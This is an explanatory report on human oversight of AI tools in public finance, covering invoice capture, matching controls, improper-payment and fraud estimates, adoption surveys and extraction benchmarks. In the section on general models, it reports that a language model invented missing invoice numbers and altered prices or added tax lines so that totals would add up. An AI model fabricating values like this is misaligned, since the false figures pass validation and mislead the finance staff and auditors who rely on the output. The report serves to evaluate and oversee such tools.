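# Human Oversight of AI in Government Finance: Invoice Reading, Spending Analysis, Chatbots and Fraud Detection

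## Public payments, the four kinds of AI tool, and what oversight means

Governments make huge numbers of mostly routine payments, such as supplier invoices, grants, benefits and tax refunds. Some of the offices that handle these payments, from national treasuries to small-city accounts departments, have started to use artificial intelligence (AI) for four jobs. Invoice capture tools use optical character recognition (OCR) or a language model to turn invoices into data fields. Analysis and forecasting tools sort past spending and project budgets. Chatbots answer questions from taxpayers, suppliers and staff. Fraud-scoring tools rank payments and claims so that investigators know where to look first.

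All four kinds of AI tool make mistakes, and the mistakes involve public money. Human oversight means the arrangements that let named people understand, check, overrule and stop an AI tool, and that make them answerable for the result. Few people who write about these tools oppose it, but what it involves in practice is less settled and depends a lot on the stage of the payment process at which the tool is used.

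### One payment, from order to audit

The details of public purchasing differ between cities, but the order of events is fairly standard. Suppose a city's parks department wants 40 benches at $600 each. The parks manager files a request. A budget officer confirms that the council has approved enough money for park equipment and reserves $24,000 of it, and a purchasing officer sends the supplier a purchase order. Some weeks later, a truck delivers 38 benches to the depot, where a storekeeper counts them and signs for 38. The supplier then emails an invoice for 40.

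At this step, invoice capture software enters the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date, the amount and the bank account into the accounting system. A clerk would otherwise type these in. A clerk then corrects the entries, or nobody looks at them, which accountants call straight-through processing. The system then compares the invoice with the order and the receipt (a three-way match) and should stop at the two missing benches, worth $1,200. If the storekeeper had signed for 40 without counting, the invoice would have passed the match, however accurately the software had read it.

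Next, somebody codes the cost by assigning it to an account in the ledger, such as park equipment or building repairs. Software can suggest the code from earlier invoices. A wrong code doesn't change who gets paid, so the supplier has no reason to complain, and the error can stay in the ledger for years. Analysis and forecasting tools take their data from that ledger, so if park benches were coded as building repairs, next year's forecast for repairs would include their cost.

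A manager with authority over the budget line approves the invoice, the treasurer's staff release the payment, and the system posts it to the ledger. A fraud-scoring tool can work before or after the release. Before release, it can hold the invoice because, for example, the supplier's bank account changed last week. After release, a flag can only start an attempt to recover the money. The chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government for Congress, called checking after payment "pay-and-chase" and described it as costly and inefficient in testimony to a House subcommittee (Thomas, 2026, *Fraud and Improper Payments*). It is still the more common approach. *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), by the UK's National Audit Office, examined 14 uses of data analytics by public bodies. Eleven looked for wrong payments after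 the money had gone, two tried to stop them beforehand, and one did some of each.

Chatbots are mostly peripheral to this chain. A supplier might ask one when the city will pay, or a new clerk might ask which code to use for benches. The answers don't move money by themselves, but a clerk who acts on a wrong one may. Vendors want such tools to handle more of the payment process. Cook's *Embracing AI in the Budget & Finance Office*, a slide deck from the government software company OpenGov, describes "agentic AI" that takes a typed request and carries out the process. Its first example is routing an invoice.

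At the end of the year, auditors draw a sample of payments and ask for the order, receipt, invoice and approval for each one. If software filled in the invoice fields and proposed the accounting code, the auditors will also want to know who accepted them and what that person could see at the time.

Much of the software in this chain isn't AI in any interesting sense, which matters when judging later claims about what AI has achieved. The National Audit Office describes a range of data analytics, from a basic check that a body paid a supplier only once to AI. The largest success in Thomas's testimony came from a rules-based tool. The Small Business Administration, a US federal agency, used it to screen every pandemic loan it had made under the Paycheck Protection Program before September 2020, and found $4.7 billion in loans that went to ineligible recipients or were spent on unauthorised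 things.

### Controls, errors and fraud

Internal control is the set of routine checks an organisation uses to make sure its payments and records are right. In the bench purchase, the reserved budget, the signed receipt, the match and the manager's approval are internal controls. None of them requires AI, and ordinary controls can affect large sums. According to GAO's *Improper Payments*, published in April 2026, estimated wrong payments in Medicare's fee-for-service programme (which pays doctors and hospitals for treating older Americans) fell by $2.9 billion in a year. The health department credited better controls over prior authorisation, a check made before the patient gets the service, but GAO says sampling error could explain part of the drop.

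AI tools can weaken segregation of duties, the rule that no one person may order, approve and pay for the same thing. Somebody who could do all three could invent a supplier and an invoice and pay the money into their own account. When the duties are split, the same theft needs an accomplice. If a single software package reads the invoice, suggests the code, performs the match and scores the fraud risk, several people still handle the payment, but each of them may be looking at the same field that the software filled in at the start. If that field is wrong, their checks will tend to fail together. Whether this happens depends on how the office sets up the package. For example, a storekeeper's count stays independent of the software as long as the storekeeper counts the benches before seeing the invoice.

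Fraud and improper payment are different, though newspapers often merge them. An improper payment is one that the government should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, whether or not anyone cheated. The US statute, as Thomas sets it out, covers underpayments as well as overpayments, and includes duplicate payments, payments to ineligible recipients, payments for goods that never arrived, and payments that leave out a discount the government was owed. Fraud means obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation, and only a court or similar body can establish it.

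If the city pays for 40 benches, it has made an improper payment of $1,200. Whether the supplier committed fraud depends on what the supplier knew. The warehouse may have miscounted, or the firm may short-ship every city it deals with. Software can find the $1,200, but it cannot establish intent from one invoice, although a pattern across many invoices may be good evidence. A "fraud detection" tool therefore produces at most a list of cases worth having a person review. An office that treats the list as a set of findings has skipped establishing intent, which fraud requires.

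Such a tool can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a correct case that the tool wrongly flags, for example a second genuine order of benches that looks like a duplicate invoice. A false negative is an incorrect case that it misses. Most tools produce a score, and the office chooses a threshold above which a case goes to a person. Lowering the threshold catches more of the bad cases and flags more of the good ones. (How many flags turn out to be right also depends on how common bad cases were to begin with.)

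The two errors harm different people. When a tool misses a bad invoice, all taxpayers share the loss, which may never be discovered. When it wrongly flags a good invoice, a small supplier waits for its money. If it wrongly flags a benefit claim, a household may go without income or face an accusation. A finance office that measures its tool only by money recovered will see the bad invoices it misses but not the valid invoices and claims it wrongly flags.

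### Three things called oversight

People use "oversight" and "human in the loop" for at least three activities, often without noticing. Thomas calls a human in the loop vital "to ensuring oversight of the data and processes", which seems to mean watching over a system. Cook insists in slides that no public-sector AI system should run without "final human validation", which sounds like a person signing off each output. Here "human in the loop" has only the second meaning, that a person must decide before the tool's output takes effect.

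Approving each case is the most familiar oversight activity. The clerk compares the captured fields with the invoice and accepts or corrects them. This can catch any error visible in a single case before money is paid. But the clerk is unlikely to notice that the software has misread every invoice from one supplier since that supplier changed its layout, unless the same clerk happens to get them all. The work also grows with volume, which constantly pushes clerks to look less carefully or at fewer cases. The National Audit Office found that departments had not always put enough staff on reviewing flagged payments to get the best return from their tools, so even flagged payments were not reliably reviewed.

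Monitoring the system means looking across cases. Someone tracks how often clerks correct each field, samples the invoices nobody reviewed, checks whether the tool flags some kinds of supplier or claimant disproportionately, and has the authority to change the threshold or switch the tool off. This can detect the changed layout, but usually only after some wrong payments have gone out, because it takes several errors to reveal a pattern.

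Holding someone to account means that a named official, typically the finance director, has to explain a wrong payment or a false accusation to the council, the auditor, a court or the person it hurt. This doesn't catch errors directly, but it gives the official a reason to fund the other two activities and gives the injured person somebody to go to. It can go wrong when the office names the clerk who clicked "approve" as the responsible person after giving that clerk 400 invoices to approve in a morning.

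An office can easily have one of these without the others. If a city clerk approves every invoice but nobody keeps statistics on the corrections, the city has approval without monitoring. A benefits agency might keep excellent statistics on a scoring tool while no particular official can say why a given family's payment was stopped. When a government says a tool operates "with human oversight", it helps to ask which activity it means, who does it, and what that person can stop.

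### Why public money is different

Private firms also pay invoices, use the same software and lose money to fraud, but three features of public finance change what oversight has to achieve.

The first is that public spending needs legal authority. The city may buy benches only because the council voted money for park equipment. If it buys them with money voted for road repairs, it has broken a rule, even if the benches are excellent and cheap. The US statute defines a payment as improper by reference to legal, contractual and administrative requirements. Of the improper payments that federal agencies estimated for fiscal year 2025, GAO classes $8.4 billion as "technically improper", roughly meaning that the right recipient got the right amount but the agency broke a rule in paying it. A private firm would barely count that as a loss. An AI tool, or the person checking it, therefore has to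 get the authority right as well as the amount and the payee, and the authority is usually not printed on the invoice.

Citizens also cannot switch to another agency when a scoring tool stops their tax refund or housing benefit. A bank's customers can leave if it keeps blocking legitimate payments, which puts some limit on how many false positives the bank will tolerate. Pressure on a government agency has to come from appeals, politicians, courts and auditors, all of which are slower.

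Governments are also audited in public. A large company's auditors report mainly to its owners, but an audit office (the independent public body that audits a government's accounts and spending) reports openly to the legislature, and often examines whether the spending was lawful and worthwhile as well as whether the accounts are accurate. GAO has reported on improper payments in its audits of the US government's consolidated accounts since fiscal year 1997, and has found that they represent a material weakness in internal control because the government cannot determine how large the problem is. Investors also use government figures. In The Bond Buyer's 2026 opinion piece *AI can speed municipal finance but not own the numbers*, a municipal bond issuer points out that city finance teams write the budgets, resolutions and notices that investors then analyse. A mistake in the city's figures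 carries over into the work of anyone who relies on them.

Like other organisations, public bodies decide that some checks cost more than they save, and they often check only a sample of payments. But they have to be able to defend those decisions in public.

### How much money goes wrong

Three large numbers turn up in almost every argument for putting AI into public finance, and they measure different things.

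The latest US total for improper payments is about $186 billion, for fiscal year 2025. GAO compiled it from federal agencies' own estimates for 64 programmes. Overpayments made up $153.1 billion and underpayments $10.0 billion. A further $14.3 billion was "unknown", meaning that agencies lacked the documents to tell whether the payments were right. By law, agencies must count such payments as improper. Unknown and technically improper payments together make up roughly an eighth of the total, and the amounts paid in these cases may have been correct.

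The total is also incomplete. It leaves out Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a cash welfare programme that spent about $16.5 billion in the year, because the health department says the law prevents it from calculating an estimate. Agencies' inspectors general have called the estimates for some other programmes unreliable. *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025*, an analysis by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a budget think tank, finds that the 64 programmes cover some $4.5 trillion, about three-quarters of federal spending other than interest. Improper payments come to around 4% of that money. Rates vary widely between programmes, with 6.1% for Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) and 32.7% for the Earned Income Tax Credit.

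Year-on-year changes also need careful interpretation. The total rose by about $24 billion from fiscal year 2024, mostly because it included programmes that had reported nothing the year before. One of these, a pandemic grant scheme for theatres and other venues, added $10.1 billion. Some of the rise was real. Medicaid's estimate went up by $6.3 billion, which the health department attributed to more errors in checking eligibility and screening providers as it phased out pandemic rules.

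The fraud figure depends much more on modeling. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimated that the federal government lost between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, based on data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022. GAO divided fraud into cases settled by a court or similar body, suspected cases that had been detected, and undetected cases. It collected investigation records, inspectors general's reports and confirmed fraud figures, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. Ninety percent of the results fell inside the published range. Nobody has data on undetected fraud, so that part of the estimate rests on assumptions, and GAO acknowledges that the result is sensitive to them. The White House's Office of Management and Budget disagreed with the estimate. GAO stood by it, partly because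 it was in line with estimates from the UK and from a professional association of fraud examiners.

The range excludes fraud against federal revenue, such as tax evasion, and fraud against federal programmes at state and local level unless federal authorities investigated and reported it. It includes years of emergency pandemic spending, and GAO warns against reading it as a forecast. *U.S. GAO's Fraud Estimates* (Donovan, Dunahoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the range as 3 to 7% of annual federal spending, but GAO's denominator is obligations, meaning legal commitments to pay, which may lead to payments only in later years. GAO also says that nobody should apply those percentages to a single agency or programme, so a city treasurer or a software salesman can't properly use them to estimate one city's fraud losses.

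Subtracting one of the two American figures from the other gives nothing meaningful, because they differ in method and coverage. Agencies estimate improper payments for only some programmes, using a method that was not designed to find fraud. GAO's simulation covers all federal programmes and operations and includes a guess at how much fraud went undetected. This is why reported improper payments, which averaged about $212 billion a year over 2018 to 2022, are below even the bottom of the fraud range, although fraudulent payments are a kind of improper payment.

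In the UK, the National Audit Office puts taxpayers' losses from fraud and error in 2023–24 at £55 billion to £81 billion. This includes money that government should have received, such as tax, as well as money it paid out, so in that respect it is broader than either US figure. The estimate does not separate fraud from error or show how much better tools could save. The Government Digital Service, which sets the UK government's digital strategy, has suggested that data analytics could save as much as £6 billion a year, but it extrapolated this from one example at the benefits department to the whole of government and did not subtract the cost. The National Audit Office advises caution with that number, which seems right.

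These totals have two further gaps that matter for oversight. First, a city cannot use them to work out how much it loses on supplier invoices. About 73% of the US improper payments arise in five areas: Medicare, Medicaid, the Earned Income Tax Credit, food assistance and the venue grants. GAO's list of programmes with large increases includes something closer to the bench purchase, one of the Defense Department's systems for paying contractors, which accounts for $1.4 billion. Second, all three totals cover money that went astray and include almost nothing about false positives. When an agency wrongly refuses a claim outright, there may be no payment to examine, and when a mistaken fraud flag delays a payment for weeks, the supplier bears the cost rather than the treasury.

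### How far finance offices have adopted the tools

The most direct evidence on finance chiefs is *CFO Priorities for Advanced Technology Adoption* (2025), by AGA, a US association for government financial managers, and the consultancy Guidehouse. It draws on an online questionnaire, interviews and roundtables conducted between May and August 2025 with more than 100 chief financial officers, comptrollers, deputies and other finance executives in federal, state and local government. Of those surveyed, 68% believed their finance teams were unaware of AI or not using it, 65% believed their organisations used it minimally or not at all, and 76% expected "minimal to limited" adoption over the next fiscal year. More than half (54%) either had no approach to governing AI yet or planned to rely on existing frameworks.

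These figures reflect executives' perceptions, and executives may not know which AI tools their accounts teams use. The first question also doesn't distinguish teams that have never heard of the tools from teams that have decided against them. Still, this group is unlikely to understate adoption by a very large margin, and almost 75% had explored or were using AI for their own productivity, so unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the low figures. AGA contrasts them with GAO's count of over 1,100 AI uses at 11 federal agencies, and suggests that finance lags behind the rest of government.

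The closest thing to a 2026 survey of municipal finance officers is a survey of public-sector finance and operations leaders by Euna Solutions (2026), which sells cloud software to public bodies across North America. The sample was 58 people, according to TechIntelPro's *Euna Solutions Report* (2026). Of the agencies surveyed, 57% were "actively exploring or learning about AI" and 16% were piloting small projects. Only 1.6%, or about one respondent, reported broad deployment in their departments. Euna concludes that AI's measurable value lies in procurement, budgeting, grants and payments. Because the company sells products in those areas, this conclusion deserves less weight than the low adoption figures, which a vendor has no obvious reason to invent.

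Other vendors' numbers need similar caution. *AI at the Local Level* (Grace, 2026), written for Tyler Technologies, another government software firm, reports on responses from 109 public-sector leaders, 54 of them municipal officials. Among the city respondents, 67% named internal efficiency or automation as a top priority for the next 12 to 18 months, and 44% were experimenting with generative AI such as chatbots and drafting tools. The first figure doesn't measure deployment, and experiments with drafting are little evidence of how cities use AI in payments. Cook's slides state that more than 80% of "enterprise finance teams" are expected to use AI-driven automation or decision tools by 2026. The slides cite no source for this forecast and don't define the group, which may not include any governments.

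Broader surveys produce far higher figures, and much of the gap comes from how the questions are worded. *AI increases, barriers remain*, an article in the British local government magazine The MJ, reports a Local Government Association survey in which more than four in five councils used AI to support "human resources, administration, procurement, finance and cyber security". A council that used a chatbot only to draft job advertisements would count. The Bond Buyer, the trade paper of the US municipal bond market, polled 74 municipal finance professionals in late 2025. Its *2026 Predictions Report* shows that only 18% of them worked for issuers, the governments that borrow, while the largest group worked for broker-dealers.

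Use by individual employees does seem common. The *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026), from the New York State Association of Counties (NYSAC), found that 188 of 299 county employees (63%) actively used at least one generative AI tool. This sort of use is the hardest to oversee because no finance director decided to install the tools. In a January 2025 survey of 2,000 US public employees, reported by ICMA, the association of city and county managers, nearly half already used AI tools at work, and 28% said the results were "rarely or never reviewed".

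Officials seem more comfortable with AI that provides information than with AI in decision-making. In *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages, and found moderate comfort with the first use and much less with the second.

Australia's finance ministry has made a similar line official. The Department of Finance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, last updated in May 2026, says the department does not use AI for decision making and administrative action, or in compliance and fraud detection. The department does use AI elsewhere. It leads the Australian public service's AI plan, runs a general-purpose chat tool for other agencies, and lets its own staff use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise information, analyse data and answer policy and process questions. It refuses any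 use that still carries medium or high risk after safeguards. The statement is the department's own account, and the boundary it draws is less firm than it looks. If an official reads an AI-written summary and then decides on spending, the official has made the decision, and the department would presumably classify the AI use as workplace productivity. Any error in the summary can still affect the decision unless the official checks the original documents.

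## Reading invoices by machine

Invoice capture is the simplest case of officials relying on a machine's version of a document. Once the software has filled in the fields, almost everyone in the finance office works from them, so an error carries into the approval, payment and ledger unless a later check catches it.

### From image to ledger

Suppose the invoice for 40 benches arrives as a slightly crooked scan. The software first straightens the page, raises the contrast and removes specks. Character recognition then turns the marks on the page into text with positions, such as "24,000.00" near the bottom right and "14 May" near the top. Next, the software has to find the fields, which means working out that 24,000.00 is the total due and that 14 May is the invoice date, not the delivery date.

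The software also converts each value into a standard form, and it can make a mistake here even if it read the text correctly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of "1.250,00 EUR". A European reader sees one thousand two hundred and fifty euros, but software with American settings might store a little over one euro. Lonkar recommends storing the printed text separately from the converted value, so that a reviewer can tell whether the reading or the conversion failed.

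The tool gives each field a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the value is to be right. The software then validates the invoice by looking up the supplier and order number in the city's records and checking that the net amount and tax add up to the total. The three-way match comes next. If the order doesn't already have an account code, the software suggests one. A routing rule then sends the invoice to a person if any score falls below the threshold, any check fails, or the amount exceeds a set limit. Otherwise the invoice goes straight to posting and payment. Products differ in the order of these steps, and some models do the recognition and field-finding in a single pass.

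The person who receives a routed invoice needs more than the extracted value. Lonkar's list includes the exact printed text, its place on the page, the conversion rule, the score and the result of each check. Many tools don't supply the place on the page. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents. The general vision-language models, which take an image with instructions and write out an answer, returned no source location by default. Even the best system scored 46.4% for returning the right value together with its correct location. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells that system, so its first place deserves some caution, but the company had no reason to understate its own product's score. Without a location, a reviewer has to search the whole invoice, and a hurried one may only check that the value looks reasonable.

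### Templates, trained models and general models

Template OCR is the oldest approach. For each supplier's layout, someone marks the box where the total appears, and the software reads whatever is in that box. It can mistake a 3 for an 8, or it can accurately read the wrong figure because the supplier has moved the total and a subtotal now sits in the box. Some offices instead search the recognised text with handwritten rules, which are also brittle. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on 750 synthetic cheques with four fields each, and none of the cheques had all four fields read correctly.

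Trained document models use labelled examples to learn where fields tend to be and what surrounds them. They cope with small changes in layout but can fail badly on documents unlike the training set. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, cite an earlier classifier for Spanish electricity bills. About 91.9% of its labels were correct on layouts from its training set, compared with 67.2% on new ones. Patel and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on cheques all dated 2024, then showed it 400 Indian-style cheques from another collection. It returned the same date, 06/05/2024, for every one. A format check would not have caught these errors, because the date is valid.

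General language and vision models need no training on the office's own invoices. A developer describes the fields in a prompt, perhaps with an example or two. With this approach, Gómez and Sánchez got scores of 96% to 98% on the electricity bills, including on layouts that did not appear among the examples. The comparison with the older classifier is slightly biased toward the new models, because converting the bills to text lost some material in margins and images, and the researchers did not score those fields, which a finance office would still need.

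General models also produce plausible values that are not on the page, which template OCR hardly ever does. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, analysed the mistakes of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on real receipts. When a receipt had no invoice number, the model often made one up. When the line items didn't add up to the total, it sometimes changed a price or added a tax line that didn't exist. The researchers counted 516 invented values from Gemini, against 248 from a much smaller model that they had trained on receipts. The small model typically left a field empty instead, which it did 849 times. An empty field is much better for a finance office than an invented value, because any system can detect it and send the invoice to a person.

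Invented values are a particular problem because they can pass validation. Adding up the line items will almost always catch a randomly misread digit, but not a price that the model has altered to make the sum work. It also seems unwise to show the model the purchase order while it reads the invoice, because the model might copy the order's figures, and the match would then compare the order with itself. Poor scans probably make the problem of invented values worse. According to *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), which tests models on degraded receipts, invoices and identity cards, developers usually train models on the assumption that the input is clean.

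### What recent tests measured

*Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison on invoices. It tested eight general models on three sets of documents and counted a field as correct only if it matched exactly, apart from spacing and date formats. Most other tests report F1, which combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of the values on the page that the system found. A perfect F1 is 1, or 100%.

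| Test | Documents | Measure | Selected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berghaus and colleagues | 500 clean synthetic invoices | Fields exactly right | Gemini 2.5 Pro 96.5%, GPT-5 96.0% |
| Berghaus and colleagues | 350 scanned invoices | Fields exactly right | Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%, GPT-5 88.0% |
| Berghaus and colleagues | 1,000 scanned receipts | Fields exactly right | Gemini 2.5 Pro 87.5%, GPT-5 69.2% |
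| Wang and colleagues | 2,000 real receipts, tickets and hotel bills | F1 over 19 fields | Gemini 3 Pro 74%, GPT-5 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Supply-chain and other transactional documents | F1 over all values | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 99.0%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 98.2% |
| Patel and colleagues | 750 synthetic cheques | F1 over four fields | GPT-5 92.8%, best trained model 98.5% |

Accuracy varies widely, and it depends more on the document than on the model. Models read clean, computer-generated invoices with few errors. Scans with stamps and handwriting are harder, and receipts are harder still, partly because Wang and colleagues asked for details that the page only implies, such as whether "$" means US or Canadian dollars. On line items alone, GPT-5 scored 49% and Gemini 3 Pro 58%. Accuracy also fell with length in the test by Zhang and colleagues, where Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9%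 on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over fifty, mostly because general models stopped early and left out whole records. A city that receives one long consolidated phone bill for all its departments should expect this problem.

The way an office sets up the tool can also reduce accuracy. Berghaus and colleagues compared giving models the page image with first converting the page to text using a popular open-source tool. On scanned invoices, the best result was 92.7% with images and 64.0% with converted text. They also found that models made by far the most errors on bank account numbers on the clean invoices, typically because they read a zero as the letter O. The datasets are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, in which case they would score lower on an office's own invoices.

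These measures treat every error as equal. Traditional OCR tests do this even for single characters, so a misspelt street name counts as much as a lost minus sign. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built around financial facts, because the standard scores failed to pick up errors like the lost minus sign. Lonkar would set a separate error limit for each critical field, so that excellent reading of addresses could not make up for poor reading of amounts.

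### From fields to whole invoices

Vendors usually quote accuracy per field, but a city needs the whole invoice to be right. One wrong field makes the whole invoice wrong, so accuracy per document is always lower, often by a lot. On the cheques, GPT-5 had the best F1 of the commercial systems that Patel and colleagues tested, at 92.8%, but it got all four fields right on only 41.7% of them. It read nearly every amount and bank name correctly and made most of its mistakes on dates and payees. GPT-4.1, an older model, had a slightly lower F1 but got more whole cheques right.

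A hypothetical city receives 50,000 invoices a year, each with eight key fields, and its software reads each field correctly 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the software would read all eight fields correctly on about 92.3% of invoices (0.99⁸). The other 7.7%, about 3,860 a year, would have at least one field misread. At 92.7% field accuracy, which the best model achieved on scanned invoices, about 45% of invoices would have at least one error.

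Errors are not really independent, because a bad scan tends to spoil several fields together. The software misreads 4,000 fields a year in this example, which would make 4,000 invoices wrong if each error were on a different invoice, but only 500 if the errors came eight to an invoice. Assuming independence therefore gives an estimate near the top of this range, though the real number of wrong invoices could easily be in the thousands.

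Suppose the city posts 70% of its invoices without human review, and 0.5% of those are wrong. That is 35,000 unreviewed invoices a year, 175 of them with errors. Some errors will be harmless, such as a date that is one day out, but a wrong payee or amount may cost thousands of dollars. The estimate of 175 assumes that the confidence scores and checks send roughly 95% of the bad invoices to a person. If the city had picked the 70% at random, about 2,700 bad invoices would have gone through.

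### Confidence scores and calibration

The confidence scores that general models give themselves are far from good enough for this. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a paper from the Singapore bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two models to read invoices and advertising orders and rate their confidence in each field. They then measured how often a correct field got a higher rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' ratings scored between 0.54 and 0.74.

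One reason is that a model's confidence mostly reflects the probability it assigned to the text, rather than whether the field is correct. In one of the bank's examples, a model took the time stamp on a printout as the invoice date and gave a confidence of 0.94, probably because the characters were easy to read. Running the model several times and checking for agreement doesn't help much either, because many errors are systematic and the model returns the same wrong value each time.

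Jin and colleagues built a separate score from the sharpness of the image around the value, the value's position compared with earlier documents of similar layout, simple rules, and whether a second model gives the same answer. They set the threshold so that no more than 10% of the accepted fields would be wrong. Under that limit, the models' own scores allowed 0.1% to 7.0% of fields to be accepted without review, while the new score allowed 49% to 72%.

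That is a large improvement, but it is still a long way from the illustrative city. A 10% error rate is far too high for payments, and when the researchers tightened the limit to 5%, the share of fields cleared on the real invoices in the test fell from 49% to 28%. The share of whole invoices cleared would be lower still, because an invoice can go through without human review only if all its key fields clear. The two models were fairly cheap and read only 52% to 64% of fields correctly, so an office with a stronger model should do better. But a finance director should ask for evidence from any vendor who promises 70% straight-through processing at an error rate of 0.5%, which is much better than this experiment achieved.

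A score is calibrated if, among all the fields that get 0.95, about 95% are right. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) found that a score can rank fields well and still be badly calibrated. Kumar, who works for Perfios, a company that sells document-processing software, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on invoices where it got about 26% of the fields wrong. A combined score from several sources ranked the fields well, at 0.93 on the coin-toss measure, but differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Adjusting the score using fields with known answers reduced the gap to about 3 points and barely changed the ranking. The test set had only 267 fields, so these figures are imprecise.

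A finance office can check calibration without special software. It draws a random sample of past fields, including ones that nobody reviewed, and has a clerk type the values from the original invoices without seeing the tool's output. It then groups the fields into bands by score and compares each band's average score with the share of its fields that the tool read correctly. For example, if 800 of 1,000 sampled fields had an average score of 0.98 and 95% were right, while the other 200 averaged 0.80 and 65% were right, the gaps are 3 and 15 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by the number of fields in each band, is 5.4 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error.

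The top band matters more than the average, because nobody will see the fields in it. In this example, the tool's scores imply 2 errors in every 100 top-band fields, but the true number is 5. The office should also check amounts, payees and bank accounts separately, and repeat the exercise whenever the vendor changes the model. Finding no errors in a small sample means little. Lonkar explains formally why zero observed errors never prove a zero error rate. An office would have to check about 600 randomly chosen unseen invoices and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% are wrong.

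### What the three-way match catches and misses

The match is a good check for errors in price and quantity. If the software reads $24,000 as $240,000, the invoice will not agree with the order. The match also catches short deliveries, like the 38 benches, which even a perfect reading of the invoice would not reveal. Many offices allow a small tolerance so that rounding and freight charges don't block payments, but errors within the tolerance will pass.

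Invoices for electricity, rent, legal fees and emergency repairs often have no purchase order to be matched against. If the machine misreads the total on an electricity bill, only a validation rule or a manager who remembers last month's bill can catch the error, and neither is as strong a check as an order with a price on it. Offices that rely on matching should therefore set stricter thresholds for invoices without an order, or send them all to a person.

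Duplicate invoices are easier to catch when there is an order to check them against. If the supplier sends the bench invoice twice, a system that tracks how much of each order it has already paid will stop the second one. Without an order, the system typically looks for the same supplier, number and amount. That check can miss a duplicate if the supplier resends invoice 1047 as 1047-A, or if the supplier resends it unchanged and the software misreads the zero as an O. Messy supplier records can also let duplicates through. UHY's *AI in Accounts Payable* (2026), an article by a consultancy that advises US governments, points out that one supplier may appear several times in the records under slightly different names. Two copies of an invoice could then look like bills from two firms.

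Changed bank details are the most dangerous gap, because the match doesn't check which bank account will be paid. A fraudster who knows about the benches can send a convincing invoice with the right order number, the right amount and a new bank account. The software will read it accurately, with a high confidence score. International account numbers contain check digits, which catch nearly every misread character, but the fraudster's account has valid check digits too. The city can protect itself by paying only the account already in the supplier's record, and by changing that record only after calling the supplier on a number it already had. UHY recommends software alerts for changed payment details, but these help only if somebody then makes the call.

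The match doesn't test the account code either. An error is unlikely when the order already assigns the benches to park equipment. But when the software picks the code, it can record a repair bill as equipment even though the amount, supplier and receipt all match.

A match between an invoice and an order doesn't establish that anyone had authority to buy. *TRACE* (2026), a paper about tracing the mistakes of AI agents, gives a worked example of a $45,000 consulting invoice. The amount agreed with the order, and the agent treated the match as satisfied even though the order's procurement approval was still pending. Current policy required that approval above $25,000, but the agent followed an outdated written procedure. The supplier's record was also flagged for procurement review, but the procedure didn't include a step to check for this. A new clerk following the same procedure might well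 have made the same mistake.

### Results from public bodies

Error rates from a named city, state or national shared-service centre would be better evidence than any benchmark, but they are hard to find. UHY lists plausible uses in public accounts payable but names no government that has measured them. PayIt's *AI in government payments*, a blog post by a company that sells payment software to governments, quotes an unnamed state IT leader who uses AI for bill matching and real-time reconciliation, "reducing human intervention". It doesn't give the number of bills, the reduction in intervention or the number of mistakes. The post also cites Idaho's chief information officer, Alberto Gonzalez, as saying that AI can increase throughput without staff changes, but it gives no figures and doesn't tie the gain to invoices. Only the vendor reports these results, and they are too vague to check.

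This is not very surprising, since few finance departments in the surveys reported broad use of AI. But it means the case for invoice capture in government rests mainly on laboratory tests and private firms' experience. Three figures from even one city would make the evidence much stronger: the share of invoices it posts without human review, the error rate in a random sample of those, and the error rate under its old manual process. The manual rate matters because clerks mistype invoices too, so a tool with a 0.5% error rate might be an improvement.

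### Electronic invoices

The surest way to avoid reading errors is to use structured electronic invoices. These are data files in which the supplier's system has already labelled the total, the order number and the other fields, so the city's system can import them directly. A PDF attached to an email is not a structured invoice, because a person or a machine still has to read it. European Union law has required public bodies to accept structured invoices in a common format for larger contracts since 2019 or 2020, depending on the type of body.

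When suppliers send such files, misread digits, misplaced fields and invented values largely disappear, along with the need for confidence scores on those fields. Suppliers can still make mistakes, such as billing for benches that never arrived. The format also doesn't show whether the council approved the money, whether the benches are the ones the city ordered, or whether a new bank account belongs to the supplier. The city still needs the match, the supplier records and a manager's approval.

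Some electronic invoice formats also introduce a small new problem because they combine a data file with a readable PDF, and the two can differ by accident or design. A manager who approves the invoice after looking only at the PDF has not checked the figures that the system will pay. The simplest fix is to show the approver the imported data next to the order and the receipt.

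## Analysing and forecasting spending

Once the bench invoice is in the ledger, software can compare it with everything else the city has paid. This can reveal problems that a single invoice wouldn't show, such as a second payment for the same benches, or a supplier who shares a bank account with a clerk. The methods range from simple spreadsheet checks to machine learning on years of records. Most produce a list of payments for somebody to investigate, but forecasting tools produce a number that somebody has to accept or change.

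### Duplicates and near-duplicates

A search for exact duplicates misses invoice 1047 when the supplier resends it as 1047-A, so many tools add fuzzy matching, which looks for records that are nearly the same. A common measure is edit distance, the number of single-character additions, deletions or changes needed to turn one entry into the other. These two invoice numbers are two edits apart. The software reports pairs that are close enough on several fields.

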